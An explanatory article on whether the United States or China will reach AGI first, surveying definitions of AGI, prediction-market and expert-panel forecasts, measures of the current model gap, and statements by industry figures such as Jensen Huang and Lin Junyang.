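# Will the United States or China reach AGI first? Forecasts and their evidence

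## What would it mean for a country to reach AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, although several companies say they are building it. Forecasters have estimated its arrival date for years, and newer forecasts address whether the United States or China will reach it first and how long the other country would then need to catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gives the usual reason for considering only these two countries, which is that they produce the best models and have most of the world's AI research and computing power. Europe has money and talent but, in scaling01's view, has shown no serious interest in competing.

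Private companies build the leading models in both countries. As of late 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI (Grok). The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also trains large models. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier includes only models that people outside the developer can use.

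Four technical terms recur in this debate. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that firms such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design for this work. American export controls limit which AI chips China can buy. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is an example. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer that is behind gain some of the stronger model's abilities without having its parameters.

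### What forecasters mean by AGI

虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 in a piece on automated weapons production that almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. "Artificial intelligence" had by then come to cover spam filters and chess programs, so Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's earlier use.

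Since then, the meaning of AGI has drifted so far that people who agree on what a system can do disagree on whether it is AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another AI veteran, thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly general system would not have to read the entire internet first.

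Forecasts need a firmer definition of AGI. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collected the definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of researchers tend to ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which in one common version means carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter definition compares the machine with the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Other definitions concern consequences, such as "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

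*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten cognitive domains, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory the greatest weakness.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

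The choice of definition can also change whether a single system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. Three others did not, including one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the economic family gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the individual verdicts are probably out of date because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, since they measure different things.

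Even if everyone used the same definition of AGI, someone would have to decide how reliably a system must perform to meet it. Huxiu's article reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of 70 minutes at 80%.

Forecasting platforms deal with all this by writing criteria that a moderator can check. The forecasting site Metaculus sets four for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A system must pass an adversarial Turing test (judges try to tell it from a human), assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, average at least 90% on a broad exam of expert knowledge, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. Sarma and colleagues consider this a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. But because one criterion is a robotics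 task, a country whose laboratories neglected robotics would meet the criteria late, however good its language models were.

### Announcement, capability and economic effect

One possible test is whether a developer has announced that it has reached AGI. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term was once a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but it no longer is.

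The United States arguably reached AGI first that afternoon under the rules of *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold. The market accepts a claim by an established technology company even if scientists dispute it. Despite its title, it resolves "yes" if either country makes an announcement by the end of 2030, so the 60% it displayed was not a forecast of which country would be first. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used a much narrower test in *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved…?* (2025). It required a declaration from an official government source by July 31, 2026, so a company's own claim would not count.

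Anyone can check an announcement test, but a country can pass it without having built AGI. A government whose laboratories were a year behind could declare AGI first for prestige, and the RAND initiative told its forecasters to take such political incentives into account.

By a capability test, the first country to reach AGI is the one whose laboratory first has a system that can do the work, whatever anyone says about it. Most people seem to mean this when they ask who will be first. The result depends on which abilities the test covers, because a country can be level in one field and well behind in another. In July 2026, scaling01 judged the Chinese model Kimi K3 comparable to current American models at coding, while on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath it trailed a seven-month-old American model.

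The order of the countries could reverse under an economic test. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, then people build it into widely used products, and then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. These stages can be far apart. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be much shorter for AI, but there is no reason to assume it will be the same in both countries.

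China's government appears to care more about the later stages. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a committee of the US Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and are not trying to achieve AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presents a softer version of this view. It says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. It also argues that a state with AGI would gain power only by applying it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. So it is quite possible that an American company will build the first AGI but that AGI will show up first in China's economic statistics.

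Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI has some influence over the result. Huxiu's article names four leading definitions, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the researcher François Chollet, and notes that Chinese developers had no part in setting them. If a Chinese laboratory claimed to have reached AGI first, the debate would start from standards written mostly by its American competitors.

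### When a company's model counts as a country's

No government is building AGI the way the US government built the atomic bomb. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, an undated play-money market, gave a government or group of governments a 9% chance of being first. Five named American-owned developers had a combined 81%, and all Chinese companies fell under "another specific company", which had 10%.

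A forecast about countries needs a rule for assigning each company's work to a country. The RAND initiative credited a country with the work of any organisation "based in or affiliated with" it. That rule is easy to apply to Moonshot or Anthropic, but both Britain and the United States could claim the models of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner. It is also unclear which country should get credit for a Chinese model that gained much of its ability through distillation from an American one, or for an American product built on Chinese open weights. scaling01 sorts models by the laboratory's home country, and forecasts with no stated rule presumably do the same.

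A country can be credited with reaching AGI first without its government controlling the system. If OpenAI gets there first, the US government would not automatically own or command what it built. A forecast that the United States will be first is mainly a forecast about a few companies in California.

These firms may reach AGI in private. Sarma and colleagues expect a new capability to exist first inside the company that developed it, perhaps without any evaluation that could settle whether it is AGI. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but scaling01 notes from its documentation that employees had access to a version from February 24, six weeks earlier. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests. The Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) reports in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) that an OpenAI executive expects an AGI system for internal use by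 the end of 2026. Outsiders might learn of such a system only much later.

Secrecy can distort the comparison between countries as well as the apparent date of AGI. If American laboratories hold their best models back for three months and Chinese laboratories release theirs immediately, the American lead will look three months shorter than it is. In an extreme case, the second country to build AGI could be the first to show it. If AGI develops gradually, as abilities accumulate, there may be no single day of arrival. The Center for a New American Security treats this gradual development as a real possibility.

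### Probability, lead and gap

"America is ahead" can refer to three quantities: the probability that the United States reaches AGI before China, the lead at the threshold (the time between the first country's arrival and the second's), and the gap between the two countries' models today. Only the gap can be measured now. The other two are forecasts, and one cannot be inferred from the other.

Two forecasters can give the same odds that America will reach AGI first while expecting very different leads. Suppose one expects an American lead of 6 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the other expects 24 months, with a standard deviation of 16. If both use a normal distribution (a bell curve), each puts the chance that America is first at about 93%, because a tie lies one and a half standard deviations below each expected lead. Asking them only who will be first would miss their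 disagreement about the size of the lead, which matters to a government deciding how much time it has.

Today's gap between the leader and the follower can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and it is estimated from past data. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability, so estimating it requires a guess about the follower's future pace.

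On a hypothetical scale of model capability, the best American model scores 120, the best Chinese model scores 108, and AGI is at 144. If American models have been gaining 2 points a month and continue to do so, the best one scored 108 six months ago and will reach 144 in twelve months. Whether the United States reaches AGI first, and by how much, depends on how fast Chinese models improve from here.

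| Chinese gain per month | Backward-looking gap today | Forward-looking gap today | American lead at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 2 points | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 points | 6 months | 4 months | none (a tie) |

The backward-looking gap is six months in every row, but the lead at AGI ranges from two years to zero. The lead at AGI is a forward-looking gap, measured on the day the leader reaches AGI. Forward-looking and backward-looking gaps are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed.

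Most published figures are backward-looking, and they can seem more reassuring or more alarming than forward-looking figures for the same models. scaling01's trend lines from July 2026 gave about 6 months looking backward and 11 looking forward. But scaling01 counted the 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview in April. Counted from the day of the analysis, as in the definition above, the wait was a little under 8 months.

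## What do prediction platforms and expert panels say?

In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of the first general AI system was November 8, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Only 98 people had forecast on the platform's question about companies, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* Questions comparing the United States and China have drawn even fewer people, and even perfect forecasts on most of these questions would not show which country will be first.

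### Questions that name the two countries

The market whose title most closely matches this question, *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* on Manifold, had three traders in May 2026. An announcement by either country counts as "yes", so the market's odds don't show which country traders expect to be first.

In December 2025, the 25 traders in Manifold's market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* gave the United States 39% and China 22%, with Singapore next among named countries at 6%. If the winner is either the United States or China, these figures imply a 64% chance for the United States, or 39 / (39 + 22), and 36% for China.

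That 64% is still a forecast of economic growth rather than of AGI. The market pays out on the first country whose real GDP grows at an annualised rate of more than 30% for at least one quarter, if the market's creator judges that the growth is clearly linked to AI. That means growing by about 6.8% in three months. A country could build AGI and take years to grow that fast, or never do so, while another country rented the same AI and reached the threshold first. Singapore's price makes sense under these terms because, although it has no frontier developer, a small economy can grow by 7% in a quarter more easily than a huge one. The market also runs until 2070, so a trader who spots a bad price may wait decades for the payout.

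In 2025 Metaculus asked how many months ahead of everyone else's American AI would be on a set of benchmarks at the start of 2027. Eleven people had made forecasts, too few for their median to be strong evidence, and a benchmark lead in 2027 would not necessarily mean reaching AGI first. An older Metaculus question asked for the ratio of notable American machine-learning systems to Chinese ones, and its eight forecasters gave a median of about 4.2. That ratio doesn't measure which country has the best system.

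Two other questions are about what the governments will do. On Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, ten traders in December 2025 gave a 40% chance that China's top leadership would clearly commit to AGI before 2027. A commitment counts only if at least three of five signs appear, such as an official national AGI goal with a rough timeline. In June 2026, 110 Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030.

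### From companies to countries

Forecasts about which company will develop AGI first have more participants than forecasts about countries, and they give rough bounds on each country's chances. In June 2026, the 78 forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. These figures appeared beside another Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* The three American companies total 81%, which leaves at most 19% for all Chinese companies, other American companies and everyone else combined. Metaculus opened the question in August 2025, and an early reading, with 61 forecasters, gave the same three companies a combined 74%. Anthropic's rise from 18.2% accounts for the whole increase.

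The 81% for the United States includes Google DeepMind. Crediting DeepMind's work to Britain would remove Alphabet's 33 percentage points from that total, leaving 48%. The classification matters because The Information reported that two separate Manifold markets had DeepMind as the favourite to build AGI first.

The play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave American-owned developers 81% and left at most 10% for Chinese companies. It had 60 traders in November 2025. If nobody has revealed AGI by 2030, it pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so its prices are partly a forecast of who will be ahead in 2030. It also credits the organisation that leads the research over the one that funds it, so if Stanford built AGI with Google's money, the university option would win.

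A Chinese government project could also reach AGI first. In October 2026, 97 Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project in any country. On a separate question, 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group would be a for-profit corporation.

Together, the company questions imply that these crowds give China well under a 20% chance of reaching AGI first. But the crowds are small and probably share some forecasters.

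### Forecasts with a known outcome

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but a few narrower forecasts about Chinese AI have resolved. In May 2023, two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), posted *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The community of 136 forecasters gave it an 83% chance, and it resolved "yes" on May 28, 2024, nineteen months before the deadline.

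The forecasters were right, although the standard may have been easy to meet. A commenter on Manifold's *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important to AI?* pointed out that the United Arab Emirates had produced the first non-American frontier model under the rules of a similar Metaculus question. Few people would place the Emirates at the frontier of AGI development.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative used small, checkable questions in its *Artificial Intelligence* topic to address the broader issue of whether the American advantage would grow or diminish. In October 2024 it asked whether a Chinese organisation's language model would reach the top three of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard within twelve months. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by users' preferences between two answers. According to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page, the crowd's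 forecast was 24% in late November, down from 28% three weeks earlier. The final forecast was 30%, with 88 forecasters. DeepSeek-R1 took third place on January 23, 2025, less than four months into the twelve-month period.

Seven weeks later, Metaculus asked whether a Chinese model would score higher than every OpenAI model on the same leaderboard at the end of March 2025. The 32 forecasters gave it a 26% chance, and it did not happen.

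The Brier score puts these results on one scale. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | 83% | yes | 0.03 |
| Chinese model in the Arena top 3 within a year | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
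| Chinese model above all OpenAI models, March 2025 | 26% | no | 0.07 |

The average is 0.20, a little better than always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to establish a track record. The one bad miss came from underestimating how soon a Chinese model would climb, and the AGI forecasts could contain the same mistake.

Metaculus lets people forecast one question on the assumption that another resolves a certain way. On the assumption that China would have a frontier lab before 2026, Metaculus (2023) showed a median date of April 19, 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than the general system in the main AGI question. The ordinary forecast on the same page was September 15, 2027. The 17-month gap arose because one forecast had closed while people kept updating the other. Both had been forecasts of the same event since May 2024, when the assumption came true, so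 the gap doesn't show that a Chinese frontier lab brings AGI closer. Even a fresh pair of forecasts would not show cause and effect, because a world where China has a frontier lab is probably also one where AI is moving fast everywhere.

### Leaderboard markets

Far more money has gone into bets on whether a Chinese model will top a leaderboard. Polymarket's version for 2025 had 893 traders and $338,000 in volume, according to Struct's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 in 2025*, a page on a site that tracks such markets. Prices for 2026 have been low:

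- In January 2026, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a Chinese organisation a 10% chance of having the top model on LMArena's text leaderboard on November 13.
- Polymarket's contract stood at 8% in May, with 140 traders, on Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*. A Chinese model needs the top score at any one moment in the year.
- Kalshi's contract stood at 12% in June, on Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*, a page in a crypto wallet that lists the contract. The model must hold first place alone, unless it shares it with another Chinese model.

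More recent market prices are for narrower contests than the race to AGI. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that Polymarket's contract for the best model of October 2026 had Google at 70%, Anthropic at 23% and Meta at 3.5%. That left about 3.5% for all other companies, including every Chinese one. OpenAI was below 1% only weeks after its president had welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", so traders were not pricing closeness to AGI.

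Kalshi also runs a market on which company will lead LiveBench, a coding leaderboard, at the end of 2026. Traders had made no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu in August, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was then ninth with 81.45 points, against 85.99 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. The American firm Abacus.AI had trained Kimi K3 further, and the resulting model was fifth. If an unlisted company like Abacus.AI finished first, all nine of Kalshi's contracts would pay nothing, and it would be hard to say which country had won.

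Markets settled by subjective judgement don't help much. In April 2025, the 43 traders on Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gave a Chinese company a 3% chance, but the market's creator reserved the right to pick the winner based on personal judgement of the models.

### Forecasts of catching up

The group forecasts that most directly address the future gap between US and Chinese models come from Sentinel, a team of forecasters who track global risks. After Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would match it by March 2027, about nine months later. They defined a match as a score of at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one number.

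In April the same team had forecast when an open-source model would match Claude Mythos Preview. Their average answer was December 15, 2026, about eight months after Anthropic launched it, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The two forecasts are only roughly comparable, because an open-source model need not be Chinese and a 73% chance by a given date is different from an average date. When a reader asked about the difference, a team member replied that the forecasts seemed consistent because Mythos and Fable were at a similar level. The same forecaster expected Chinese models to reach that level if current trends continued, but thought a chip shortage could halt those trends.

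### Expert panels

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Few people answered near the middle. The survey did not include a question about who would reach AGI first, and "two or three actors" could mean the United States and China or a few companies in the same country.

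Only 17% of respondents who gave their profession worked in AI or computer science, and 84% of all respondents were based in North America. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 or older.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would be a better place to ask which country will reach AGI first. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public, and has devoted one wave to security and geopolitics. But the main findings it published from the waves on AI research and AGI timelines include no forecast of which country will be first, or of the American lead.

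LEAP's AGI forecast is still relevant because each country's odds depend on when AGI arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance of most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050. Under the demanding definition used, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

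If AGI arrives in 2030, the companies ahead today have a good chance of still being ahead. By 2050, there would have been time for several generations of chips and companies, so today's lead would be a much weaker predictor of the winner. A forecaster who expects AGI late could therefore accept every measurement of the current gap and still give China close to even odds.

LEAP's experts may expect AGI too late. In the late-2025 survey on AI research, their median forecast for the best score on a hard programming benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges.

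A future LEAP question about countries would also need careful wording. According to comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose an outcome, but an early report presented that share as the outcome's probability. The institute has since corrected the error. Someone who was 95% sure that the panel would split 60 to 40 in favour of "the United States was first" would answer 60% if asked what share would choose that answer, and at least 95% if asked how likely it was to win.

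## What do researchers, company leaders and think tanks expect?

Very few researchers, executives or think tanks have given a probability for which country will reach AGI first. Most estimate how far behind Chinese models are today, or predict who will "win" the AI race, which can mean building the best model, selling the most AI or getting the most use out of it. Many also stand to gain if people believe their claims.

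### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, a blogger assessing China's importance to the future of AI wrote that the United States was "much more likely" to create transformative AI before China, especially if it came within 5 to 15 years, and gave the claim a 70% probability. A reader asked for separate probabilities that America would be first overall and that it would be first if transformative AI came soon. The blogger agreed, and explained that they had made the claims first and added the probabilities afterwards.

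The 70% could mean either that America has a 70% chance of being first or that the blogger is 70% confident that America is the strong favourite. Someone who is 70% sure that America has a 90% chance, and otherwise thinks the odds are even, gives America 78% overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). The same post also gave an ambiguous 65% to a statement that combined three claims: that a second-place China could still be important, that it might be only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably grow. When the reader asked which claim the number belonged to, the blogger gave the three claims 90%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to about 65%.

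*China-AI forecasts*, a 2024 forum post, gives no percentage. Its author thinks China is very unlikely to mount a meaningful challenge to AI firms in the United States and allied countries without political reform, and doesn't expect such reform while Xi Jinping is alive. The argument is mainly about economic growth. A poor country can grow by copying established technology such as steelmaking, but to become rich it needs new firms that work near the technological frontier. Such firms are less likely to appear where people get rich through state contracts and the government protects old firms. Of the 53 rich countries and territories the author counts, excluding oil states and microstates, only Singapore and Hong Kong are not democracies.

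A commenter replied that China's average income is a poor guide, because its advanced technology comes almost entirely from the coast. Eight coastal provinces and municipalities have 480 million people, half the country's GDP and an income per head of about $18,000. Later events support the commenter, since DeepSeek-R1 reached the top three of Chatbot Arena in January 2025 although China had neither reformed its politics nor become rich. But a high leaderboard rank is well short of reaching AGI first, so the forecast has not failed.

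Another comment assumed that an American laboratory would build AGI first and predicted that China would follow within about a year, or in two to four years if the key ideas somehow stayed secret. In the commenter's hypothetical example, the winning American training run uses only 5% of the country's AI computing power, and China has a tenth as much computing power in total. If China put all of it into one run, that run would be twice the size of the American one, so China could follow quickly despite being far behind in total computing power.

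*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published in May 2025 by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that China is unlikely to "sustainably surpass" American AI leadership by 2030, the target year in a plan Beijing published in 2017. The analysts compared the countries on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute, and found no area in which China clearly led. They assumed that American development would keep its current pace and advantages.

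The word "sustainably" matters because the analysts also expected Chinese models to lead at times or in some sectors. China could reach AGI first during a temporary lead, and the forecast would still be correct. Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells warnings about foreign threats, and it advises Western AI companies to guard against distillation and theft.

### Jensen Huang's changing predictions

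Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times on November 5, 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He was complaining about the number of new AI rules that American states were considering. The journalist Nolan (2025) reports that he also blamed Western cynicism, export restrictions and Chinese companies' easy access to energy. Within days he took the prediction back, clarifying in a statement that Nvidia posted on X that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

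Nolan notes that Huang may have had a vested interest. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls keep out of China, so a warning that those controls are helping China win is also an argument for letting Nvidia sell more. Huang also argued that the ban could push Beijing to close the technology gap on its own (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025, *Will China win the AI race?*), which could be true even though it suits Nvidia.

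Huang's later statements were more favourable to the United States. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his view that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, although China's energy capacity was growing much faster than America's. By July 2026, he saw "zero possibility" that China would force American companies out of the market (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He was arguing that Americans should be free to use Chinese models, so he had a reason to make those models sound harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had warned that the same models threatened the American lead, also have an interest, because restrictions on Chinese models would remove cheap competitors. Anthropic has also described a scenario in which America leads by 12 to 24 months.

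Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, and Marketplace's *What does Huang's ouster mean for the global AI race?* (2026) asked whether his departure gave China an opportunity. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that he was soon back as chief executive. On December 3 he told a Senate committee that America "must win the global AI competition" and responded to reports that a customer had diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) sets out this goal but does not predict who will achieve it.

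Over the first eight months of this period, Chinese models improved while Huang became more confident about America. His statements tracked Nvidia's policy needs more closely than the gap between American and Chinese models, so they are weak evidence about which country will reach AGI first.

### The Beijing panel of January 2026

The best-known estimate from inside China's AI industry comes from a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) organised in Beijing on January 10, 2026. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is an abridged English transcript.

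Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called it "a dangerous question" because speakers at such an event weren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20% and added that this was already very optimistic. His main reason was that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also said that American companies put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while his own team needed most of its compute to meet delivery requirements.

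News reports gave different versions of this answer. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes Lin as saying "below 20 percent", a difference too small to matter. Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026) makes a larger change, describing the estimate as the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". A Chinese company could take the lead without one, for example through better engineering or because its American rivals slowed down. The transcript is more reliable because it includes the question Lin was answering.

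In either version, Lin was predicting who would lead between early 2029 and early 2031. If an American company built AGI in 2028 and a Chinese one overtook it in 2030, the event Lin gave a 20% chance would have happened even though America had reached AGI first. His figure is close to the probability that Metaculus's company question implied for China in June 2026, which was at most 19%, but the two probabilities are for different events.

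Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high" but gave no number. Yao argued that China quickly copies whatever others discover and often improves on it, as it did with electric cars. But Yao said China would need to make its own lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), find business customers willing to pay, and produce more people prepared to take risks on unproven ideas. Chinese teams can reproduce a proven method within months, Yao said, but tend to avoid problems that may have no solution, such as continual learning. If AGI depends on solving a problem like that, skill at copying would help China follow closely behind whoever solves it, but not get there first.

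Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned in a talk at the same summit that the gap "might still be widening". Most of the best American models are closed, and Tang thought success with open models was leading Chinese developers to overestimate their progress. DeepSeek did not attend, apparently because it was finishing a new model, so its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not on the panel.

Lin and Tang's caution is more believable because both had reasons to sound confident. Lin was speaking at an event that celebrated Chinese AI, and Tang's company had just listed on the stock market. But their caution may also have been useful to them. Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for innovation, and Li ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute. Lin's estimate is also getting old. He gave it six months before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Caixin Global (2026)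 reported in March that he had left Alibaba.

### Estimates of the current gap

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a CNBC podcast in the same month that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind", as quoted in Gülen's *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (2026). But TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he suggested the gap would close within months. Hassabis's quoted words describe how far behind Chinese models were at the time, and China could stay a few months behind for years.

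Hassabis also said that Chinese companies had not produced scientific breakthroughs, and attributed this to mindset more than talent or hardware. His explanation is close to Yao's worry about risk-taking, but Lin put more weight on compute. If Lin is right, a large new supply of chips could let China overtake the United States, whereas if Hassabis is right, it would mostly help Chinese developers copy American advances faster. Hassabis runs one of the competing American-owned laboratories, so he is not a neutral judge of where breakthroughs come from.

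Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to shrink from months to weeks in July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article acknowledges. Chow also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who doubted that "anybody truly knows what's going on".

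The lead soon looked longer again. Shortly after its release, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence ranking. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from four American companies, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In that story, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile". An estimate made just after a major Chinese release will usually show the gap at its smallest.

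*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily on October 9, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On the hypothetical scale from the first section, where the best American model scores 120, a 3% gap is 3.6 points. That is less than two months of progress at 2 points a month, but more than seven months at half a point a month.

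Former US officials tend to measure the lead in chips. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Pottinger (2026) testified to the House in January, citing Xi's April 2025 instruction to the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. Both men favour strict export controls, and a large American lead in chips helps to justify them. Xi's remark is useful evidence because it came from the Chinese side, although a leader who wants officials to work harder has reason to stress the gap.

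### AGI, leadership and adoption

The forecasts of who will be ahead are about quite different things:

| Forecaster | Date | Subject of the forecast | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *China-AI forecasts* | 2024 | a serious Chinese challenge in the race for transformative AI | very unlikely without political reform |
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | lasting AI leadership by 2030 | China unlikely to overtake |
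| Jensen Huang | November 2025 | "the AI race", undefined | China wins (soon withdrawn) |
| Lin Junyang | January 2026 | most advanced AI company in three to five years | 20% chance that it is Chinese |
| Yao Shunyu | January 2026 | most advanced AI company in three to five years | "quite high" chance that it is Chinese |

Only the 2023 blog post and the 2024 forum post are about who will build something close to AGI, and both favour the United States. Only Yao still gave China good odds, with conditions attached.

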